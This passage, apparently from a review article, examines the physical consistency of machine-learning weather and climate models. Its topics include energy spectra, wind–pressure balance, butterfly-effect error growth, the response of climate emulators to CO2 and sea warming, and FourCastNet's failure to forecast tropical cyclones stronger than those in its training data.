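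*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), an early paper on the problem, found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts began to lose energy at wavelengths of 500 to 700 km, mostly within the first day, even though the model's grid points are about 28 km apart. Typhoon Doksuri, which struck East Asia in July 2023, shows the practical effect. Its central pressure reached 944 hPa. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather had predicted 986 hPa and the IFS 957 hPa.

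Training that rewards forecasting the middle of the possible outcomes explains much of the blurring, but apparently not all of it. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In the first day, the ensemble average kept nearly all its fine detail, while Pangu-Weather lost a good deal. After five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy in large weather systems than the ensemble average did. Its forecasts were therefore not clean estimates of the average.

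Kasteleyn and colleagues measure blurring by dividing the forecast's energy at each wavenumber by ERA5's. They define the effective resolution as the wavelength at which this ratio falls below one half and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row.

| Effective resolution (km) | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
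| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

The figures for the IFS and NeuralGCM are the shortest wavelengths the test could measure on their grids, so neither model lost half its energy at any scale tested. FuXi also had too much energy at the finest scales, which may be noise from its grid.

But the ranking depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 90% of ERA5's energy instead of 50%, NeuralGCM's effective resolution after ten days is about 2,500 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's. Kasteleyn and colleagues prefer the 50% cut-off partly because the stricter one makes NeuralGCM look worse than they think it is. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to measure how good NeuralGCM is.

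Newer models have largely overcome this failure. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared five-day forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and four learned ones, each with 50 members: GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, the first version of AIFS ENS, and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. At a height of about 5.5 km, the three purely learned ensembles had realistic amounts of energy at small scales, where E should fall roughly as k⁻³. NeuralGCM, the hybrid, did worst on this measure, with too little energy beyond k = 70, or below about 570 km.

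A forecast can have a realistic amount of energy but in the wrong places. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a Springer Nature Communities post about another 2026 study of GenCast, describes maps of how sharply the wind changes from place to place. Real jet streams have crisp edges, which appear on such maps as thin filaments, but GenCast's maps have a grainy texture, like static. The spectrum cannot show this difference because it measures only how much energy there is at each scale.

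Chen and colleagues also looked at how energy moves between scales. Large-scale air flow behaves roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, in which energy passes on balance from smaller eddies to larger ones. They subtracted each model's starting spectrum from its later spectrum:

ΔE(k) = E(k, later) − E(k, start)

By four and a half days, the physics-based ensemble had lost energy at small scales, as expected. NeuralGCM had too, although it lost less at the smallest scales. GenCast and AIFS ENS had gained energy at small scales, while FourCastNet 3 had hardly changed except for an artificial peak near 400 km. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the random noise used to produce the different ensemble members. GenCast and AIFS ENS draw this noise independently at every point, whereas NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 3 use random patterns that vary smoothly over the globe.

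This test is harder to interpret than the plain spectrum. ΔE is a net change, so a decline at small scales could come from smoothing as well as from energy moving to larger scales. NeuralGCM's solver filters out its shortest waves. Chen and colleagues suggest this filter as a reason for the model's missing energy, and it may also have helped the model pass this test. All the forecasts also began on the same date, 26 June 2021.

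### Balances between forces

The geostrophic wind is the wind at which the Coriolis effect and the pressure-gradient force would cancel exactly, and not just nearly:

u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y,  v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

Here x points east and y north. Φ is g times the height of a surface of constant pressure, and f is twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude. At 45°N, if the pressure surface drops 100 m over 1,000 km towards the north, the geostrophic wind blows from the west at about 9.5 metres per second.

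Real winds depart from the geostrophic wind, and these departures are important because they make air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. A good forecast's winds should therefore depart from it about as much as real winds do. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather weakened the geostrophic wind and weakened the departures even more. He then calculated vertical motion from the horizontal winds, since air that converges near the ground has to rise. Averaged over the oceans for a few days in September 2023, Pangu-Weather's vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in forecasts by the version of the IFS used to produce ERA5.

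Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the typical gap between a forecast's wind and its geostrophic wind, and subtracted the same gap in ERA5. After ten days the excess was 0.2 metres per second for the IFS, 1.8 for Pangu-Weather and 2.1 for GraphCast. NeuralGCM's was −0.5, so its winds were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5's. FuXi's excess was 29 metres per second, so its winds were only weakly related to its pressure field. Noise may account for part of this, because the geostrophic wind is calculated from a gradient, which magnifies small jumps between neighbouring grid points.

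Bonavita found Pangu-Weather's departures too weak, while Kasteleyn and colleagues found them too strong. Both may be right, because they measured the departures differently. Bonavita averaged their size poleward of 20° latitude. Kasteleyn and colleagues used a root-mean-square measure, which gives large departures extra weight, and included latitudes down to 10°, where f is small and dividing by it magnifies minor errors in Φ.

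Hydrostatic balance links temperature to the thickness of a layer of air, since warm air takes up more room:

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R × T × ln(850/500)

The subscripts are pressures in hPa, R is the gas constant for dry air, and T is the layer's average temperature with a small correction for moisture. All the models were more balanced than ERA5. After ten days the difference was about 12 m²/s² for both Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM, or just over a metre in a layer about 4 km thick. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the learned models' result to smoothing. They also explain that most of ERA5's imbalance comes from interpolation and data assimilation, so a model that does not reproduce those artefacts has hardly broken a physical law.

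### The growth of tiny errors

All chaotic systems are sensitive to their starting state, but meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however small the starting error. There would be no such limit if forecast errors doubled every two days whatever their size, because each halving of the starting error would add two days of useful forecast. In detailed physics-based simulations, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the possible gains add up to four days.

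For the real atmosphere, the limit seems to be about two weeks. Tiny errors grow first in areas of convection, where they scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, and then spread to larger and larger scales. To test a model, researchers start several runs from almost identical states and track the difference kinetic energy,

D = variance of u + variance of v

across the runs. It should shoot up from a tiny starting value.

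Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grew so slowly in the model that predictability appeared to have no limit. Their larger 2026 study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. They reduced the usual uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth of its size. For comparison, they ran the German physics-based model ICON on a grid fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly.

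None of the six models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid error growth. In others, errors grew rapidly but because of numerical noise, and for some models the result changed when Selz and Craig ran the same network on a different type of processor. NeuralGCM failed even though it has a physics-based solver, so such a solver is not enough to produce the effect, at least on a coarse grid.

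Chen and colleagues report that learned ensembles still reproduce rapid early growth in spread poorly, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 km, the physics-based ensemble started with its spread already at its maximum. The three purely learned ensembles started with about as much spread, so they had no room for fast growth. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of that spread and did not catch up. At scales of 4,000 km and above, all four learned ensembles spread at realistic rates. Growth at these larger scales matters most for today's forecasts.

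### Physical consistency and dynamical fidelity

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* that a future model could pass all these tests and still produce forecasts that evolve in the wrong way. They distinguish physical consistency, which means satisfying known requirements such as conservation laws, from dynamical fidelity, which means changing over time as the real system does.

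A point moving round a circle is enough to show the gap. Let its position obey

dx/dt = −wy,  dy/dt = wx

where w sets the speed of rotation. The squared distance from the centre never changes, because

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2x(−wy) + 2y(wx) = 0

The terms cancel for every value of w, so a model whose w is 5% too high passes the conservation test perfectly. But by the time the real point has gone round the circle ten times, the model's point has gone round ten and a half times and is on the opposite side. If the circle has a radius of 1, the error is then 2, the largest possible.

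Another model has the right speed but loses 1% of x² + y² on every turn, so it fails the conservation test. After ten turns, its predicted point is still in the right direction from the centre and only about 0.05 too close to it. That error is one-fortieth that of the model that obeys the conservation law.

Lassen and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If F is the true rule of change, each physical requirement rules out some false rules, and adding requirements can only shrink the set that remains. A complete list of requirements would leave only F, but nobody can write down and test a complete list for the atmosphere, and a partial one may leave rules that are very different from F. Tests of totals can also miss errors that cancel. For example, if a model moves air to the wrong place within a region, the region's total mass is still correct.

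One remedy is to test how particular processes unfold. Lassen and colleagues studied the winter circulation of the Arctic stratosphere, which they summarise with an index called the Northern Annular Mode. They took 772 dates when the index was close to neutral, from 46 winters of ERA5, and looked for earlier conditions that predicted how it would change over the next ten days. Candidates included winds, temperatures and the activity of planet-sized atmospheric waves in various regions and periods.

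They narrowed 7,875 single conditions to 283 that predicted the index reliably across winters. They then searched more than four million combinations and kept 672. A combination might be strong upward wave activity when the background wind was already weak. For each combination, they ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, FengWu, from the same dates, and compared the average path of the index with ERA5's.

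FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time. Over days six to ten, its temperature error was 1.8 °C, against 2.2 °C for Pangu-Weather and 2.3 °C for GraphCast. But Pangu-Weather, which Bonavita had criticised for blurring and weak vertical motion, most accurately reproduced the process the index measures. Its average path was off by 0.09 of the index's standard deviation, against 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast. When the index was about to fall sharply, FengWu had the largest error of the three, at 0.33.

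These results show that a model with lower overall error does not necessarily represent a given process more faithfully. They are weaker evidence that FengWu has learned the wrong dynamics. Some of the predictive conditions cover up to 30 days, but the models receive only their starting states, so the input may have lacked the necessary information. Lassen and colleagues also caution that the relationships are predictive, not causal, and that they hold for ERA5 but may not hold elsewhere. Most of the winters fall within Pangu-Weather's training years, which makes its good result less impressive.

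### Forecasting better with less physics

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned models forecast well partly because some physics is missing from their data. The ERA5 training data leave out individual clouds and other small, fast processes, and most models are trained on snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without simulating any clouds, so it avoids the errors that grow quickly inside them.

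One study tested neural networks on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Networks that saw all the variables, at the shortest interval, showed rapid error growth much like that of Lorenz 96 itself, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

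Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. Its developers trained separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, although tiny errors grew much more realistically in the 1-hour version. This comparison isn't conclusive by itself, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast and every run adds some error. For that reason, the developers meant it only to fill gaps between longer steps. The toy atmosphere is better evidence because Hassanzadeh and colleagues also changed which variables the networks received in it while keeping the time step fixed.

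Neural networks have also been trained to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing make this practically impossible with the true equations, and tiny errors quickly grow out of control. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless reconstructed past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain this apparent breach of the second law of thermodynamics by pointing out that the coarse data omit much of the small-scale mixing that makes the atmosphere irreversible, so the network has learned a smoother system that is easier to reverse.

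Physics-based modellers also deliberately leave out some physics. Many filter out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because small, fast processes such as convection, unlike sound waves, affect the weather a great deal.

For large-scale forecasts up to about ten days ahead, failing the butterfly test is no reason to distrust a model that has a good record. Poor physical consistency also seems to be a weak predictor of poor forecasts. Kasteleyn and colleagues found only weak correlations between Pangu-Weather's errors on a given day and its scores on their physical tests that day. However, they compared days within one model, so their results don't show whether a more consistent model would forecast better.

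### When a violation matters

Someone who wants next Tuesday's temperature in Madrid loses nothing if the model's atmosphere is 0.03% too light, because the forecast's past errors already include any harm from this violation. Bonavita likewise thought that models such as Pangu-Weather could give many users useful forecasts several days ahead, if large weather systems drive the outcome and the users don't need all the variables to be consistent with one another.

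The fit between variables matters when people calculate something that the model does not forecast directly. For example, a scientist tracing volcanic ash needs vertical motion. If the forecast motion is 40% too weak, the calculation will put the ash at the wrong height and send it in the wrong direction, even if every wind map scores well. Blurring matters to anyone who needs a storm's peak strength. A learned ensemble with a realistic spectrum suits them better than a deterministic model trained to minimize average error.

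Small drifts matter more the longer a simulation runs. If Pangu-Weather kept losing 0.27% of its original water vapour every day, it would have none left after about a year. The IFS, at its own rate, would lose more than a third in that time. A model that forecasts well over ten days, whether learned or physics-based, may therefore be unsuitable for simulating a climate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect missing physics to do the most harm in learned climate models, which are often trained on data averaged over large areas and whole days.

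LMU Munich, where Craig works, warns that the learned model in the 2023 study would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is because it lacks the butterfly effect. An agency that relied on the model when deciding whether to pay for better satellites might wrongly expect each improvement to extend forecasts by the same amount indefinitely. Current forecasts are little affected, because the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, according to an earlier estimate that Selz and Craig cite.

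It is less clear what a violation of physical laws implies about forecasts of weather unlike any in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the physics missing from that data partly explains why learned models struggle with unprecedented extremes, but their experiments do not test this.

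## Whether learned models respond correctly to changes never observed

A weather model's forecast scores measure how well it predicts weather that actually happened. People also use simulators to estimate what would happen under different conditions, such as a sea that is 4 °C warmer. A model can forecast well and still get these estimates wrong.

For example, suppose mornings in a valley are 8 °C colder after clear nights than after cloudy ones. Of this difference, 5 °C arises because clouds hold heat in, and 3 °C because clear nights tend to come with colder air. A predictive question is about what usually follows from an observation. Someone who sees a clear sky tonight can expect the morning to be 8 °C colder than after a cloudy night. An interventional question is about what would follow if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same. If tonight's clouds vanished but the air did not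 change, the morning would be 5 °C colder.

A model that had learned only the 8 °C difference would forecast frost well as long as clear skies and cold air kept occurring together, and its scores would not show that it answered the interventional question wrongly. A model that also receives the air temperature can in principle separate the two effects, but only if its training data include some clear nights with warm air and some cloudy nights with cold air. Predicting the effect of greenhouse gases, or of an AI agent's actions, requires answering an interventional question.

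### Disturbing an average atmosphere

Nobody can heat the real tropics and watch the result, but researchers can do it to a model. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran the first experiments of this kind on a learned weather model, Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any state in the training data. Pangu-Weather would normally change this average as soon as it ran, so they subtracted that change at every step:

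x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the network, x̄ is the average atmosphere and f is a steady push, such as extra heat. Without a push, an atmosphere that starts at x̄ stays there, so any change comes from the disturbance that the researchers add. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread outwards from its source. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that.

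One experiment with Pangu-Weather warmed the air near the equator, around the longitude of Indonesia, by 0.1 °C a day. Theory predicts winds converging along the equator, rotating flows on either side of it, and a train of large waves reaching into higher latitudes. The model produced all of these, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere, as expected. Another experiment placed a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific. Realistic storms and fronts developed from it in winter, and much weaker storms developed in summer.

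The hardest test was of the balance between wind and pressure. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, by 100 m in one region and left the wind and temperature unchanged. Air should begin to flow into the low, and the Coriolis effect should then turn it until it blows around the low. After one hour, Pangu-Weather produced a wind of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours, the wind was twice as strong and had turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal height, and the low's depth had decreased from 100 m to 58 m. Memorised weather would have helped little, because wind and pressure are rarely so far out of balance outside the tropics.

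The last experiment started with weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. With all water vapour removed, a strong system decayed, which is correct because condensation supplies a hurricane's energy.

These results count against the idea that Pangu-Weather only matches patterns, but the tests were limited. Hakim and Masanam built the trough and the hurricane seeds from statistical patterns in ERA5, so both resembled disturbances in the training data. They also did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They relied on theory for the expected shape of the response and roughly how fast it should develop, so a response of half the correct strength might have passed. Pangu-Weather also fails to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, so its success with larger disturbances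 does not extend to all disturbances.

### Correcting a forecast with true temperatures

Before space agencies pay for a new satellite, they usually give simulated observations to a physics-based model to estimate how much the satellite would improve forecasts. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tried a simplified version of this on four learned models: Aurora, Prithvi WxC, FourCastNet V2 and GraphCast.

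Each model started on 1 February 2023 and ran for 30 days, by which time its weather no longer matched reality. For the next 30 days, temperatures from a reanalysis replaced the model's own every six hours, and nothing else was changed. Separate runs inserted wind, or the heights of the pressure surfaces, instead. If a model has learned how the variables depend on one another, correcting one should improve the others. Correct temperatures, for example, imply the correct thickness of each layer of air, which in turn implies the pressure gradients and most of the wind.

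Diggikar and colleagues compared the error in each variable with its error in an uncorrected run:

improvement = 100 × (uncorrected error − corrected error) / uncorrected error

| Improvement (%) | Prithvi WxC | Aurora | FourCastNet V2 | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west wind at 2°N, after inserting temperature | 31 | 52 | 6 | −9 |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface at four latitudes, after inserting temperature | 41 to 68 | 66 to 82 | 19 to 40 | −162 to 5 |
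| Temperature at all heights, after inserting wind | 71 | 69 | 55 | 28 |
| Average over all pairs of variables | 52 | 46 | 43 | 21 |

GraphCast often got worse when it was given correct information, especially in the tropics. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted temperature at all 37 of its levels, it produced winds of almost 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, a failure of which its ordinary forecasts had shown little sign. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented these winds, and the temperature results in the table come from that restricted version. They have not established the cause, but they suspect that the way GraphCast's mesh treats the pole contributed to the failure.

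In 1969 Jule Charney, Halem and Robert Jastrow inserted temperatures into an early physics-based model and found that they could recover the wind at all latitudes, even at the equator. This was surprising because the Coriolis effect vanishes at the equator, and so does the usual balance between wind and pressure. Near the equator the method worked well only if the temperatures were accurate to about 0.25 °C. Halem tried again in 2000 with a better model, but it needed unrealistically accurate temperatures in the tropics. Diggikar and colleagues conclude that Aurora and Prithvi WxC confirm the 1969 conjecture.

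That conclusion looks too strong. If a forecast has lost all connection with the real weather but still varies as much, its mean squared error is twice the natural variance, because the real weather and the forecast each contribute their own variance. Forecasting the long-term average every day removes the forecast's share, which lowers the root-mean-square error by 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, without any knowledge of that day's wind. Prithvi WxC's 31% reduction at 2°N is hardly better. Aurora's 52% is more impressive, but its uncorrected run had also developed persistent wind errors, and removing those would improve the score without revealing much about any particular day.

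Prithvi WxC's tolerance of noise is another reason for doubt. When Diggikar and colleagues added realistic errors to the inserted temperatures, typically 0.7 to 2 °C, its improvement at 2°N fell only from 31% to about 27%. The physics-based models needed far more accurate temperatures, so Prithvi WxC may be deriving wind from temperature in some other way. Each result also comes from a single run with a single starting date.

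The experiment is also less of an intervention than it appears, because the inserted temperatures occurred together with the winds used for scoring. A model could therefore score well by learning which winds usually accompany which temperatures, just as the frost model could rely on clear skies and cold air occurring together.

### Weather forecasts in other climates

A changed climate alters many variables at once. In an early test, reported in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024), Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues ran ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, starting from every day of three years: 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023; 2023 itself; and a 2049 simulated by a physics-based climate model, about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The three weather models have since been replaced, so the test is now mostly of historical interest.

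Typical errors in near-surface temperature were about as large in 2049 as in 2023 and somewhat larger in 1955. Rackow and colleagues took this as a sign that the processes driving weather over a few days do not change much with the climate.

But the forecasts also drifted towards the climate of the training data. Starting from 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 °C in ten days. Starting from 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C a day. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.03 °C a day even in 2023, so the warmer climate explains only about half of its drift. AIFS showed almost no drift in 2023, so in ten days its 2049 forecast lost about 0.4 °C of the 1.5 °C difference between 2049 and 2023.

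GraphCast's global average temperature barely changed in 2049, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. All three models cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. Much of the sea ice there had melted in the 2049 simulation, and the models had no sea-ice input to reflect this.

A drift of 0.04 °C a day does little harm to a forecast for next week but would ruin a climate projection. The test was also easy in an important respect, because each forecast began in an atmosphere that was already warm, so the models did not have to predict how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause.

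### Carbon dioxide as a clock

Climate emulators, learned models that simulate the climate for years or decades at a time, do face that question. One of the most studied is ACE, from Ai2. Researchers usually supply the sea surface temperature, and ACE simulates the atmosphere. Some versions also take the carbon dioxide concentration as an input.

Over recent decades the sea has warmed while carbon dioxide has risen, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose an emulator learns the rule

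air warming = a × sea warming + b × rise in CO₂

and that, in suitable units, the sea temperature and CO₂ each rise by 1 per decade while the air warms by 0.2 °C. Every choice with a + b = 0.2 fits the record perfectly. If CO₂ then stays fixed while the sea keeps warming, an emulator with a = 0.2 and b = 0 predicts 0.2 °C of warming per decade, and one with a = 0 and b = 0.2 predicts none. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

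*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier versions of ACE made this error. One had learned from simulations of 1940 to 2020 by SHiELD, an American physics-based model. When Clark and colleagues gave this version the observed sea temperatures from 1980 to 2020 but held CO₂ at its 1979 level, the air near the surface warmed by about 0.3 °C, far less than in SHiELD under the same conditions. When they made the sea 4 °C warmer and left CO₂ unchanged, the air over land became colder.

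Another version was trained on SHiELD simulations of climates that had already adjusted to one, two and four times the recent level of CO₂. When CO₂ was suddenly quadrupled, it brought the lower atmosphere to its fully warmed state in about 90 days. In SHiELD this takes years, because the ocean warms slowly. The emulator's rainfall also dropped by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times too much. Most of this drop came from a built-in correction meant to keep the model physically consistent. Water vapour was rising too fast, so the correction cut rainfall to balance the water budget.

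To separate the effects of sea warming and CO₂, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year SHiELD simulations. The sea warmed steadily by 1 °C a year, while every 30 days they reset CO₂ to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level. An emulator trained partly on these simulations reproduced SHiELD's response to a 4 °C warmer sea with a typical error of 0.22 °C. It also followed SHiELD closely after a sudden quadrupling of CO₂, although it was trained on about 25% fewer examples than either earlier version.

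The new data mattered much more than added physics. A rule enforcing conservation of energy slowed the premature warming but did not eliminate it. With the new data, the emulator nearly conserved energy even without the rule. But in one of four 1,000-year runs, it suddenly shifted after five centuries to a climate 1.6 °C warmer. It also lacks inputs for methane and for aerosols, the small particles that mostly cool the climate.

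*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) instead connects ACE to a physics-based radiation code, which calculates how extra CO₂ heats or cools the air at each step. According to Clark and colleagues, the combined model produces the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after a sudden rise in CO₂. The method leaves out the effect of rapid changes in clouds, and nobody has shown that it works in long simulations with an ocean that responds.

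### Variables that the model never sees

Better training data cannot solve the whole problem if important variables are missing. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, demonstrates this with a toy system of one slow variable and two fast ones. He measures how a system responds to a small push by comparing averages over many runs:

R(t) = (average at time t with the push − average without it) / size of the push

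This quantity is useful because the response to any small, changing influence is approximately the sum of the responses to many such pushes. A model with the correct R for every variable will therefore respond correctly to small influences in general.

Falasca trained his networks on extremely long records, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure. A network trained on all three variables matched the system's normal behaviour and its response to pushes. With the fast variables hidden, the better of two networks came close to the slow variable's normal range of values, but the simulated variable took too long to recover after a push. The hidden variables carry some memory of the past, which the network lacked. Averaging the record over short intervals before training reduced the problem.

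Sea ice in the Weddell Sea looks like a case of this problem, though a toy system cannot show how serious the problem is for a real emulator. Falasca's remedy is to build small models for particular questions. He trained one on 600 years of a physics-based simulation with constant CO₂, using only 20 patterns of sea temperature and the planet's energy balance. He then gave it sea temperatures from a simulation in which CO₂ rose by 1% a year. After he subtracted the direct effect of CO₂ with a known formula, the model's trend in the energy balance was about 20% too weak.

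### Where the right answer comes from

Falasca could perturb the original toy system and compare its response with the emulator's, and Clark and colleagues could do the same with SHiELD. Without a reference response of this kind, a researcher can see that an emulator responds to a change but not whether it responds correctly.

Henn and colleagues tested learned climate models with a warmer sea. No definitive answer exists for such a world, so they judged plausibility by what physics-based climate models predict. They also withheld CO₂ from all the learned models, because earlier ones had used its steady rise as a proxy for the date and memorised when particular events, such as major El Niños, occurred.

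Learned models can be tested on recent warming in the real climate. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, trained a version of ACE on ERA5 up to 2008, again without CO₂, and tested it on 2015 to 2024. During training they hid up to 20 inputs at random to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one. This reduced its error in the warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade, but the model still warmed too slowly. The test is fair, but ten years of modest warming reveal little about how the model would respond to a sea 4 °C warmer.

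Ten years is also short enough for chance to matter. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, recommend large ensembles to separate the response to an outside influence from natural variation, but the real climate provides only one run.

Falasca suggests estimating R from observations of a system's natural fluctuations, which would not require an experiment. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a result in statistical physics, relates how a system recovers from its own random variations to how it would respond to a small push. The method works only for small pushes, and researchers must still have observed the variables that matter.

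Researchers therefore depend on physics-based models for large changes, and an emulator that copies SHiELD perfectly will also copy its errors. Clark and colleagues say it is unknown whether a purely learned model could beat physics-based models over the observed period and still respond plausibly to conditions like a sudden quadrupling of CO₂.

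## Whether learned models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data

A storm can be unprecedented even if the climate stays the same. Researchers use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. A physics-based model calculates such a storm from the same equations as any other, but a learned model has to extrapolate from weaker storms. Ordinary test scores do not show whether it can, because, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out, a random split of the data can leave similarly extreme storms in both the training and test sets. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the strongest storms and see how well it forecasts them.

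### FourCastNet without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Forecasters rate these storms from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, and stronger storms generally have lower pressure at the centre.

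Sun and colleagues used Nvidia's original FourCastNet because it was the first leading learned weather model that outsiders could train, and because newer ones take far more computing power to train. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | Data removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
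| No strong storms | Every state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Failed |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | The same, in that basin only | Partly successful there |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | The same, in that basin only | Partly successful there |

The 988 hPa threshold removes storms of roughly Categories 3 to 5. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each training set, 25 in all, starting each from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. These thresholds apply only to ERA5, which makes strong cyclones too weak. Each network ran from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

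Hurricane Lee is the clearest example. In September 2023 its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on all the data or a random subset of it went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

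The other storms followed the same pattern. Even when a forecast began with a storm below 988 hPa, these networks weakened it back towards the range in their training data. A few of the 5,100 forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. The usual failure was more dangerous than a crash because the output looked like a normal forecast of a moderate storm.

The problem did not show up in standard scores either. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

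There is little reason to expect this model to forecast storms even slightly stronger than those in its training data. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the forecast strengthening slowed sharply as soon as the real storm approached 988 hPa, the edge of the training data. This early slowdown matters because the test removed three categories of storm, while a real gray swan might be only slightly stronger than the strongest storm on record.

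### Similar storms in other places

All the training sets contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa from large mid-latitude storms. These storms did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their different physics. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds strengthen as its pressure falls. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and very low pressure in the middle latitudes often occurs with light winds. Low pressure alone was not enough, so the training data seem to need the relevant combination of conditions.

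Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. Networks that had seen no strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted that the Category 5 storms there would strengthen, with pressures often falling well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in that basin, they did about as well as the fully trained networks. The result for the North Atlantic was similar. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly indicate location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

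They later named this ability translocation, which means forecasting an event that is new to one region by learning from similar events elsewhere. They use extrapolation to mean forecasting the event by learning from weaker ones.

### What wind balance reveals about extrapolation

Perhaps the networks failed because they never learned the physical link between wind and pressure. Sun and colleagues checked this with gradient-wind balance, which applies to air moving in a tight circle:

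g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, and f is the Coriolis factor used earlier for the geostrophic wind. The new term, V²/r, is the centrifugal effect. For a 50 metre per second wind 100 km from the centre of a storm at 20°N, this term is ten times as large as the Coriolis term. The pressure surface must then rise about 2.8 metres for every kilometre outwards.

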